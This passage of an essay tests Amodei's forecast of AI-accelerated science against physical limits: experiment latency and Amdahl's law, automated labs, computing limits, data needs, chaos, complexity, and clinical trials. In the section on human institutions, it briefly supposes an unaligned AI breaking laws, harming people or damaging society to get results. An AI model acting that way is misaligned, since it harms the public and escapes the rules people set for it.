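One of the laboratory's own ideas could have done much better than the formula's 4%. Los Alamos developed two types of bomb. The gun-type bomb dropped on Hiroshima fired one piece of uranium into another, and the implosion type used explosives to squeeze a core until it went critical. A reader commenting on Wellerstein's post estimated that the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb would have been enough for three or more implosion bombs. Wellerstein replied that in 1945, after the first test of an implosion bomb, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, proposed reworking the uranium into several such bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, refused because it would take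 time and he wanted the weapon ready as soon as possible. The figure of three is only a reader's estimate, but it would mean 200% more bombs from the same uranium.

The formula misses this because a cost share measures what the project paid its scientists, and their idea could be worth far more than their pay. The share is a reasonable guide to smaller questions, such as whether 10% more physicists would have helped, but only if the managers had divided their spending so that the last dollar did equal good everywhere. Groves was buying speed, so he may not have done that. The CES function also describes only how much output comes from more thinking with the same designs and the same uranium per bomb, so it doesn't account for a new design.

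Mukunda is still right that the scientists needed the plants. He quotes Oppenheimer's 1945 testimony to Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein similarly argues that Germany's physicists were not far behind in their understanding, but the country never got close to industrial production. An implosion bomb needs less uranium than a gun-type one, but it still needs some. Better knowledge would not always have saved much money, either. Certainty that graphite would work in the reactors would have saved the $27 million the project spent on heavy water plants as a backup, which was just over 1% of its total spending.

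So the plants did limit the number of bombs, but the limit depended on the design. In the two-sector model, a design that gets three bombs from the uranium previously needed for one triples the physical sector's productivity, and therefore the ceiling. Kording and Marinescu hold that productivity fixed in all their simulations, and they list technological change in physical production as one of the additions future research should make.

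## Experiments that take time, and physical law

A laboratory can buy more machines if it runs short, but they will not make a 14-day cell culture finish in a week. Amodei's first limiting factor, the speed of the outside world, covers delays like this. He calls the fifth factor, physical law, "a starker version of the first point".

The latency of an experiment is the time from starting it to having its result. Running experiments in parallel does not shorten it, since a hundred 14-day experiments started together in separate incubators all finish on day 14. Latencies add up only when scientists need one result before they can design the next experiment, which is called serial dependence.

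### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers faced the same problem when they began to put several processors to work on one program. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors help only with the parts of a program that can use them. Amdahl's law applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest does not:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/m)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that improves, and m is how many times faster that part becomes.

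In a ten-year research project, scientists might spend three years thinking and seven waiting for experiments. If they thought ten times faster, the project would take 7.3 years, and if they thought a hundred times faster, it would take 7.03. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take seven years, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Speeding up the whole project tenfold would be possible only if waiting took at most one year of the original ten, and a hundredfold only if it took at most about five weeks.

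Amdahl's law is the CES function at σ = 0.5, with shares of time in place of shares of income, so the ceiling formula also gives 1.4 for a share of 0.3 at that σ. Economists have to take σ from studies of factories and occupations, but for a single project that alternates between thinking and waiting, σ = 0.5 follows from adding the time spent on each.

The result depends on the scientists doing the same experiments in the same order. Better scientists might need fewer rounds, and they might run some experiments side by side. The law also describes one project, while a field can take on more projects. John Gustafson made a similar point about computers in 1988 when he observed that people usually use a bigger machine to solve a bigger problem in the same time.

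### The longest chain

Research takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps. If ten experiments each take a year and each needs the result of the one before, they take ten years, however many teams work on them.

Computer scientists have calculated bounds on how long a project takes when some steps must wait for others. Let W be the total time of all the steps and C the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. With n teams, the project takes at least C and at least W/n, and it takes at most C + (W − C)/n if no team sits idle while a step is ready to start. Suppose a program has 1,000 one-year experiments and its longest chain is ten of them. One team needs 1,000 years, 100 teams need at most 20, and 1,000 teams need at most 11. Adding teams beyond 1,000 saves less than a year, because the chain alone takes ten.

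Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, and he is open to 1,000 years in the same period, though he admits this may sound absurd. Yet he is very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same hundredfold speed-up. The difference is explained by experiments that must run one after another. If a century of biology contains even three such experiments that each last a year, it takes at least three years, however much other work runs in parallel. Ten years is enough for that sequence, and any number of others can run alongside it.

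Amodei's two views are consistent only if the chain of dependent experiments grows more slowly than progress does. If a century of progress requires more than a year of waiting on experiments that must be done in sequence, and ten centuries require ten times as much, then ten centuries would take more than ten years, and his larger forecast fails. Amodei avoids this by treating the delay as roughly constant. He thinks that many biological discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on each other, so more of them can be made in parallel without lengthening the chain. This is a judgment from his experience as a biologist, and it is easier to accept for a century than for a millennium. Some discoveries do depend on earlier ones. For example, biologists found the DNA repeats behind CRISPR by sequencing bacterial genes, which they could do only after others had invented sequencing.

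Spending more money can remove some of the waiting by letting a team run experiments in parallel. If a first experiment has ten possible results and each would call for a different second experiment, a team can run all ten second experiments at the same time as the first and ignore nine of them. Doing five steps at once this way takes 11,111 experiments instead of five. It also fails when the second experiment uses something that the first one produces, such as a new strain of mice.

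Ordinary parallel work is expensive too. Niko McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, reports that the price of synthetic DNA fell from about $20 a base in 2000 to about $0.10, but has been flat or rising since 2020. Encoding a protein of 1,000 amino acids takes 3,000 bases, which cost about $300. Testing a million such proteins would therefore cost about $300 million in DNA alone. Making discoveries a hundred times faster would require either far more laboratories or far fewer experiments per discovery.

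### Fixed time and queues

The limit that Amdahl's law puts on speedup depends on what counts as unavoidable waiting. Projects are delayed both by the time cells take to divide and by the time samples spend in a queue, but better management can shorten only the queue.

The durations below for bacteria, human cells and cloning come from McCarty, and the rough figure for animal studies comes from Amodei. Chip factories keep more detailed records. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives production times for older chips, and van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025) gives them for the newest. Converge Digest (2025) has the dates for the factory that Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker, is building.

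| Work | Duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| One division of *E. coli* bacteria | About 20 minutes | Biology |
| One division of human cells | About a day | Biology |
| Cloning DNA in bacteria | Up to a week | A day or two of growth, then reactions and handling |
| Animal study | Months or more | Mostly biology |
| Processing a 7nm chip wafer | 80 to 85 days | Mostly queues |
| Processing a 2nm chip wafer | Typically 120 days | Probably mostly queues |
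| Rapidus factory, ground-breaking to first wafers | 21 months | Construction and deliveries |
| Large Hadron Collider, approval to first beam | 14 years | Design, funding and construction |

Some biological processes can also be sped up. A single *E. coli* cell takes eight hours to divide 24 times and become about 17 million cells. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that McCarty suggests as a replacement, divides every 9.4 minutes and would take under four hours. Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* describes what limits even faster division, such as the size of the genome a cell has to copy and the time it takes to build ribosomes, the large complexes that make proteins. Researchers could loosen these limits by simplifying the genome and the ribosomes. But bacteria here are only tools for copying DNA. A scientist studying how Alzheimer's disease develops in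 people, which takes decades, cannot switch to a faster species so easily.

Some delays belong to neither group. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was disturbing a reaction. Rodriques concludes that a robot would need to notice the oily film on the dish, and he expects people to stay involved until robots can. A better scientist might have suspected the gasket sooner, so the delay was partly due to a shortage of intelligence, although it would appear as experiment time in the project's records.

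A wafer goes through 600 to 1,000 or more steps in sequence to become chips, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that waiting between steps adds more to the total time than anything else. A wafer may spend one minute under the machine that prints its pattern, but wafers travel in lots of 25, so the lot can take 45 minutes to move on. Factories also keep their expensive machines busy, which lengthens the queues. If a factory has 12,000 lots in progress and starts 4,000 a month, each lot takes three months on average, whatever the speed of any one machine.

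Rapidus says that it will cut the 120 days to 50 by processing wafers one at a time, and to 15 for urgent orders. It does not plan mass production until 2027, but if it keeps these promises, at least seven eighths of the usual time was avoidable. However, urgent orders are faster partly because they skip the queue, which not every order can do.

If five of the seven waiting years in the earlier project are queues, deliveries and repairs that a very capable manager could remove, three years of thinking and two of waiting remain. The project then takes five years at the scientists' old pace and two with infinite intelligence, so the largest possible speed-up on the original ten years is a factor of 5 instead of 1.4. Amdahl's law gives no useful forecast until someone has separated the removable waiting from the rest, and I know of no such accounting for biology as a whole.

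### What automated laboratories have shortened

The clearest evidence about avoidable waiting comes from self-driving laboratories. In these laboratories, software chooses the next experiment based on the results so far, machines run it, and the software analyzes the data and chooses again (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026).

The largest gain comes from chemistry. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a search by Sargent and colleagues for a catalyst that helps turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. Their robots made metal powders and tested 30 catalysts in two hours, and a machine learning model helped choose among the candidates. They found a record-performing catalyst in five weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks by conventional methods. This twelvefold speed-up was not measured in a side-by-side comparison.

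PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a lead-free nanomaterial brighter, according to *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* in the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. It used each result to adjust the next recipe. The reactions took place in tiny flowing droplets, and each experiment took six minutes on average. If each round had needed a week of cloning, the same 120 steps would have taken more than two years.

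Gains in biology look smaller so far. Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) summarizes a *Nature* paper about a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents design and run DNA experiments, and people only restock supplies and service the machines. The laboratory ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster and matched experts' yields in making DNA. This speed-up probably comes from better use of the machines, since the enzymes still take time to react.

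At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, another system generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and 16 amino acids. The researchers then tested hypotheses about five of the amino acids, with people still doing some of the physical work, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer at North Carolina State, has similarly complained that algorithms now propose materials faster than laboratories can test them.

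Robots also save time by working overnight. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy. A machine that never stops works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. The saving is smaller for experiments that already run overnight in an incubator.

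Choosing experiments well also saves time, because fewer have to be done in succession, though each takes as long as before. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two measures of this benefit. The acceleration factor is how many times faster an algorithm reaches a target than a reference strategy, such as picking experiments at random, and the enhancement factor is how much better its results are. Reported enhancement factors vary more than a hundredfold, but they consistently peak at 10 to 20 experiments per quantity varied. A search over five quantities would therefore show its largest advantage after 50 to 100 experiments, which takes half a day at PoLARIS's pace and a year or two at one experiment a week.

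Fast results still need checking. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, became known in 2023 for a claim to have made 43 new compounds. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that, after a correction in *Nature*, readers should credit the lab with making its target compounds under corrected criteria, not with a settled discovery of 43 new materials. Checks on identity and novelty, and replication by another laboratory, come after the experiment and add time to a process that robots have shortened.

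### How close computers are to physical limits

Two of Amodei's examples of physical law, the energy needed to erase a bit and the number of transistors that fit on a chip, limit how much intelligence anyone can build. They do not directly limit what that intelligence can achieve in a laboratory, so they resemble his first factor less than he suggests. The speed of light is closer to that factor because it sets a minimum delay.

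Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least k_B · T · ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a modern chip uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit calculation, enough to erase some 50 million bits at Landauer's minimum. If the calculation needs to erase only tens or hundreds of bits, chips use roughly a hundred thousand to a few million times the minimum energy.

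Conventional (CMOS) chips will reach other limits first. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, and charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. Given these costs, Ho and colleagues estimate that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023, though they aimed only to get the order of magnitude right. The efficiency of graphics processors, which run most AI, has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, efficiency would rise 13-fold in ten years and 200-fold in about 20.

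At that pace, the limit does not constrain progress within the 5 to 10 years Amodei discusses. It could if AI made chips improve ten times faster, because 20 years of improvement would then take two. But new chips need factories, and Rapidus took 21 months just to get from bare ground to its first wafers.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that a computer can avoid Landauer's minimum by never discarding information, so that it could always reconstruct its inputs from its outputs. Known physics sets no minimum energy for such reversible computing. It needs extra memory and time, however, because the machine has to keep its intermediate results until it can run backwards and clear them. Ho and colleagues leave this design out of their estimate because it would require a very different kind of chip.

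The speed of light already matters to chip designers. At the 1.83 gigahertz of Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, light travels only 16 centimeters per clock cycle. The chip is about 3 centimeters wide, so signals can cross it in time, but a signal to the far end of a 300-meter building takes more than 1,800 cycles. Engineers therefore keep chips that work closely together near each other. The speed of light is no obstacle to the speeds in Amodei's definition. A system that writes a 500-word page in 20 seconds has 40 milliseconds per word, in which light travels 12,000 kilometers. Light's travel time also adds no noticeable delay to experiments on living cells.

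Transistor density may be the nearest limit, although no formula like Landauer's gives its value. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on about 8 square centimeters, which leaves each a square about 100 nanometers wide, including its share of the gaps. Silicon atoms are only about a quarter of a nanometer apart, but electrons leak through a transistor's insulating layers, which are far thinner than the transistor itself. If the smallest reliable transistor needed a square 30 nanometers wide, density could rise about elevenfold from the H100's level. At the traditional pace of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, that would take about seven years, some of which have already passed. The 30-nanometer figure is only an illustration, but a limit of that size would be reached within the period at issue. Manufacturers could then fit more transistors on each square centimeter by stacking them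 in layers, until the chip could no longer get rid of its heat.

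## Missing data and unpredictable systems

The Large Hadron Collider shows why Amodei chose particle physicists to illustrate his second limiting factor, the need for data. Physicists built this 27-kilometer ring to confirm the Standard Model, a set of equations from the 1970s that covers the 25 known elementary particles, and to find the pieces of a better theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (2026), they found the last missing particle, the Higgs boson, but no sign of a successor to the model. The Standard Model contains no particle that could make up dark matter, and it does not explain why matter outnumbers antimatter. If two proposals to fill these gaps predict the same results at the energies the collider can reach, no analyst, however intelligent, can use its data to choose between them.

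### How much data a question needs

Even when two theories predict different results, detecting a small difference takes a lot of data. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time, and a tester has to decide which, with a 1% chance of being wrong in either case. After n flips, the share of heads varies from one run to the next with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. The best rule is to call the coin biased if more than 50.5% of the flips are heads. To keep both errors at 1%, this dividing line must lie 2.33 standard deviations from 50% and from 51%:

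0.005 = 2.33 × 0.5/√n, so n ≈ 54,000

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test on the same flips can lower one of the two error rates without raising the other. A Nobel Prize winner therefore needs as many flips as a careful student, which is 54,000.

The number of flips needed to tell two hypotheses about a coin apart rises with the inverse square of the difference between them. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 55% of the time takes about 2,150 flips, while telling it from one that does so 50.1% of the time takes over five million. Likewise, doubling a particle collider's data shrinks the smallest effect physicists can detect by only about 30%.

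More flips do not help if the measurement is faulty. If the person recording the flips mistakes 2% of tails for heads, a fair coin will seem to land heads 51% of the time, and no number of flips will distinguish it from a biased coin. Amodei thinks biology is similarly limited more by the quality of its data than by the quantity, because biologists rarely have data that isolates one effect from the 10,000 other things going on. He once collected data on the proteins in cells, and he complains that such data doesn't show which types of cells the proteins were in or where in the cell they were.

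### What a better reasoner could infer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks people greatly underestimate what a better reasoner could learn from the same data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average IQ on Earth is 140, and one day the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star a second. After about seven weeks, the message totals some four million bits. Scientists study it for ten years and narrow it down to two main theories, one of which treats it as a picture of a five-dimensional space. A second picture supports that theory, and a third shows how objects in the space accelerate. By the fourth picture, the scientists know most of what the pictures can teach about that world's physics.

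Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be in the same position. He claims that after three frames of a falling apple it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a serious hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one. He accepts that finite data sets a limit, because a reasoner cannot expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But this limit is generous, since 20 ideal bits would be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million, and a video frame contains millions of bits.

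Real data can fall far short of ideal bits, as the coin shows. Each flip is one bit, but if the tester starts with no opinion, the first flip carries only about 0.00007 bits of information about which coin it is. Yudkowsky's limit is consistent with the 54,000 flips because the limit applies to all the bits that arrive, and only a tiny part of that data helps identify the coin.

titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, makes a similar objection about the apple. Once a few frames have shown that apples fall with constant acceleration, the two-thousandth adds almost nothing. The video also lacks the evidence that would single out Newton's law, which holds that all masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish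 measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts.

The acceleration could also have other causes. For example, titotal suggests that the camera might be on a spaceship that is steadily speeding up. This example partly helps Yudkowsky, because Einstein arrived at general relativity by taking seriously the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough space, and a superintelligence could think of the theory in the same way. titotal's objection is strongest against the claim that the superintelligence would have grounds to believe the theory. He illustrates this with a picture of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

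*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a computer scientist who writes anonymously, argues that even if three video frames contain enough information to discover gravity, probably no system could extract it quickly. Drawing conclusions from data takes a sequence of steps, and the number of steps can be enormous even when the data fully determine the answer. A system can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has, and that knowledge had to come from somewhere. The post concludes that training any AI must be slow, but it does not rule out superintelligence.

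This limit matters less for powerful AI than for the imaginary superintelligence with a webcam, because powerful AI would start with most of what people have written down. It could still need measurements that nobody has made.

### What skill can change

The earlier coin calculation assumes that the tester starts with no opinion about the coin, decides on the number of flips in advance and can learn about the coin only by flipping it. A skilled tester can improve on all three conditions.

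Suppose a researcher knows from earlier work that 99% of the coins from a mint are biased. Before she flips one, she is as confident that it is biased as someone who started with no opinion and then saw a biased coin flipped about 23,000 times. Her advantage comes from data that somebody collected by testing other coins.

She can also look at the flips as they come in and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this method in the 1940s, and it needs about 22,500 flips on average instead of 54,000. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no procedure with the same error rates needs fewer on average, so more skill can't reduce the average further.

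Designing a different experiment can save far more. If exactly one of 1,000 genes causes a trait, a biologist who switches them off one at a time may need 999 experiments. If she can switch off 500 at once, see whether the trait disappears, and keep halving the remaining candidates this way, she needs at most ten. A superintelligence could not guarantee an answer in fewer, because a yes-or-no result can always leave at least half of the candidates.

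An instrument with more than two possible results removes that limit. In a pooled CRISPR screen, biologists switch off a different gene in each cell of a large culture, collect the cells that lose the trait, and use DNA sequencing to identify which genes were switched off in them. This can find the gene in a single round, which saves time when every round has to wait for cells to grow. Greater intelligence could not have helped an analyst get the same result from the ten yes-or-no experiments, but it might have helped someone invent the instrument sooner. Amodei expects much of biology's speed-up to come from new measurement tools like this.

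### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Amodei's third factor, intrinsic complexity, covers systems that stay hard to predict even with plenty of data. His example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that attract each other by gravity. In general it is chaotic, which means that a small error in the starting positions grows exponentially. If the error doubles every T days and starts at size δ, a forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. That happens after:

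t = T × log₂(Δ/δ)

Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends this horizon by T × log₂(1,000), or about ten doubling times, and measuring a million times more accurately extends it by about twenty. The same arithmetic underlies Amodei's remark that a far better computer would predict only slightly further ahead.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) applies this to a pinball table. Each time the ball hits one of the table's round bumpers, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. If someone knows the starting position to a tenth of a millimeter, the uncertainty is as large as a bumper after three or four bounces. If they know it to the width of an atom, which is a million times more precise, they can follow the ball for about 12 bounces. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) adds that quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty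 at about the scale of an atom, so no instrument could extend the forecast much further.

A chaotic system can still be easy to predict over the period that matters to a project. The solar system is chaotic, but errors in the predicted positions of the inner planets take several million years to double, so chaos does not affect planning for a mission to Mars. Amodei's third factor limits a project only if the doubling time is short compared with how far ahead the project needs to predict.

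### Weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied case. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, large simulations of the atmosphere forecast less accurately than a guess based on the local historical climate. The meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately would add up to five days of useful forecasts in the middle latitudes. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so a gain of five days implies that errors double about every day and a half.

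At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would add 15 days, but this is probably too optimistic. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded modern chaos theory, argued in 1969 that small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. An error in the position of a thunderstorm, for example, grows much faster than one in the position of a continental weather system. So each improvement in measurement adds less time than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days and each later one added half as many as the last, the total would never exceed ten days.

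In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading physics simulations of the weather, began issuing forecasts from an AI model as well. The AI model starts from the same estimate of current weather, but it uses patterns learned from decades of past records, instead of equations, to predict how the weather will develop. ECMWF said that it beat physics-based models on many measures by up to 20%. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people had not learned all they could from the data they had. However, if errors double every day and a half, a 20% smaller error extends the forecast by only about half a day.

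Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington reported a far larger gain in 2025. They adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the ten-day forecast error by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days, twice the usual estimate of the limit. But nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the later weather. The same conditions cut the error of another AI model by only 21%, so much of the gain came from correcting for GraphCast's flaws.

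AI models may also be unreliable for estimating the limit itself. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny errors grew much too slowly in one such model, Pangu-Weather, so it does not reproduce the effect Lorenz described. So far, AI has made forecasts cheaper and somewhat better, but the estimated limit of about two weeks is still open to argument.

Forecasters can still say useful things beyond the limit. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but climate records give a good idea of how often it rains there in July. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, and that a superintelligence might do this better, but they warn that in some chaotic systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

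### Steering instead of predicting

Professional pinball players score well without predicting a dozen bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the chaotic part of the table. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* raised this as an objection to its whole argument, since intelligent agents act on the world as well as forecast it. One of them pointed out that sensitivity to small changes also makes a chaotic system easy to steer, because a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect later.

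In the pinball example, suppose a player could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimeter after every bounce and nudge it back on course. Each bounce would turn an error of 0.1 millimeters into one of 0.5, and the next correction would remove most of it, so the error would be no larger after a thousand bounces than after one. The player would need about 2.3 bits of new information per bounce to replace what the fivefold growth in error destroys. To predict all 12 bounces in advance, the player would need about 28 bits at the start.

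NASA did something similar with the three-body problem. In 1982 and 1983 its controllers used small amounts of fuel and several passes by the Moon to redirect ISEE-3, a satellite launched to study the solar wind, towards a comet. It reached the comet in 1985. A little fuel was enough because the motion was sensitive to small changes.

Another LessWrong commenter accepted the point about steering, but only for someone who keeps intervening, since a chaotic system drifts away once the interventions stop. Steering also requires a way to push the system, and nobody can push a large storm hard enough, often enough and accurately enough. But the pseudonymous essayist Gwern repeats a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that people will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. In medicine, an insulin pump with a glucose sensor can keep a diabetic's blood sugar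 in range without anyone forecasting it a month ahead. A permanent change to a patient's genes cannot be adjusted afterward, so its effects have to be predictable beforehand.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that if plans needed accurate forecasts of chaotic systems, people could not carry out plans either, yet they do. This refutes the claim that chaos makes intelligence useless, but Heninger and Johnson do not make that claim. AI Impacts, the research group that published their essay, holds that unpredictability may narrow the gap between people and a superintelligence but does not close it. Steering a chaotic system takes steady measurement and quick responses rather than long forecasts, so where steering is possible, the main limits are Amodei's first two factors, the speed of the outside world and the need for data.

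### Problems that grow too fast to compute

Some problems are hard even when nothing is uncertain. A salesman who wants the shortest route through 10 cities and back has 181,440 routes to compare. With 20 cities, there are about 60 million billion. Some methods are faster than checking every route, but all known methods that guarantee the shortest one can take exponentially longer as cities are added.

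The table shows how much a thousandfold increase in computing power helps if a computer can now handle a problem of size 100.

| How computing time grows with size n | Size within reach after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 100,000 |
| n² | 3,160 |
| n⁷ (a standard accurate method in chemistry) | 268 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 |

In the last row, a thousandfold increase adds only ten to the size, for the same reason that it added ten doubling times to the forecast of a chaotic system. The technologist Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue that AI would not improve itself explosively. He noted that computing power per dollar has risen trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, and simulating molecules is still hard. He suggested that designing minds might be similar. If the difficulty rose with the square of the intelligence designed, an AI twice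 as intelligent as its makers could design one only 1.4 times as intelligent as they were, or 70% as intelligent as itself.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies that an AI could simply copy itself to produce an equally intelligent AI. He then argues against the wider claim that most important problems get so much harder with size that even the best AI could solve only slightly larger ones than people can, and would gain only slightly from doing so.

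His first objection is that the theory usually concerns exact answers in the worst case, which practical work rarely needs. Researchers have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 points, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1.9 million cities around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. Go and chess are also very hard in this theoretical sense, yet programs beat every human player.

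Gwern also notes that the theory does not account for how fast a particular computer runs, and that people face the same limits as machines, so an AI can be far ahead of people without escaping those limits. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity. Small advantages can also add up. Using chess ratings, Gwern calculates that the program Komodo would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won about 99.8% of five-game matches.

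The chess example shows who would win a contest, but Amodei wants to know how quickly problems get solved. A drug that binds its target slightly better than a rival may capture the whole market while curing few extra patients. The point about approximate answers is more relevant to his question, but it doesn't hold for problems where an almost correct answer is useless. In encryption, for example, a key with one wrong digit does not unlock the message.

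Protein folding, Naam's example, is extremely hard to compute from the physics of a protein's atoms. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the final shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments, without simulating the physics. It had learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over five decades. This approach worked because the data already existed. In a field without such an archive, someone would have to collect one first.

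## Human institutions and the case of clinical trials

The protein structures used to train AlphaFold came from crystals and purified samples. But to learn what a drug does to people, researchers have to give it to people, which requires volunteers, consent and a regulator's permission. These requirements are examples of Amodei's fourth limiting factor, constraints from humans.

The fourth factor, human institutions, is the only one that slows progress partly because the AI chooses to respect it. A company is physically able to sell an untested drug, but the law forbids it and most people think it wrong. Amodei writes that an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals match what people want from it, would not want to break laws, harm people or damage society to get things done. An unaligned AI might do all three, but he counts that among the risks of AI and leaves it out of his forecast.

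Rules also work differently from shortages. An air force short of planes can buy one more and gain a few flights, but a hospital cannot pay to slightly weaken its duty to get patients' consent. Yet whoever wrote a rule can change it in a day with almost no resources, while nobody can change the rate at which cells divide so easily. Consent and habit are harder to change than law because no single authority controls them. An AI that convinced a parliament to allow a treatment would still have to convince each patient to take it.

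Amodei cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as technologies held back in this way. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors and the United States less than a fifth, though engineers in both countries know how to build them. Stephen Smith, who studies building codes, wrote in 2024 that a basic four-stop elevator costs about $158,000 in New York and $36,000 in Switzerland. Smarter engineers would not close that gap, because the Swiss already know how to build the cheaper elevator.

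Supersonic flight is a less clear example of institutions limiting progress. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 because the sonic boom disturbs people on the ground, and Concorde, an airliner that entered service in 1976, also burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets. Better engineering could help, because a plane with a quiet enough boom would remove the reason for the ban.

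### How long a drug takes

Companies usually test a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I checks safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tries to confirm this in hundreds or thousands of patients. In his 2024 essay, Amodei accepted that bureaucracy slows trials but attributed much of the delay to the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to show that it does more good than harm. He expects much better drugs to get through trials faster, and estimated that each would take about a year from start to finish.

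The one-year figure came up again in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei. Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei replied that he had made the same point in his essay, and that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then asked him to suppose that trials took a year, and Amodei did not dispute the figure.

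Swissinfo's *AI's next pharma challenge* (2026) reports that developing a drug takes at least a decade on average and costs $1 billion to $2 billion, with human testing taking 60 to 70% of the time. By Amdahl's law, an AI that instantly did everything before the trials would cut a ten-year project to six or seven years, a speed-up of at most 1.7 times. For any single drug, Amodei's forecast therefore depends mostly on whether trials get shorter.

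### The chance of success and the time a trial takes

*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo's 2026 reply published by Asimov Press, argues that the interview conflated two quantities. Teslo has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project that campaigns for faster trials. She attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, although in the published transcript Patel supposes it. Her criticism still applies to Amodei because his essay gives the same figure.

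Her first quantity is the chance that a drug entering trials is safe and effective, which is about 10%. Her second is the time a trial takes, which depends on recruiting patients, shipping temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals, satisfying regulators and waiting for the drug to act. Better drug design raises the success rate but doesn't shorten trials. The table shows the effect of raising the success rate to 50%, assuming that trials for one drug take about seven years, a figure Teslo gives elsewhere.

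| | 10% success | 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering trials for each approval | 10 | 2 |
| Years in trials for each approved drug | 7 | 7 |
| Approvals from 100 drugs entering trials | 10 | 50 |

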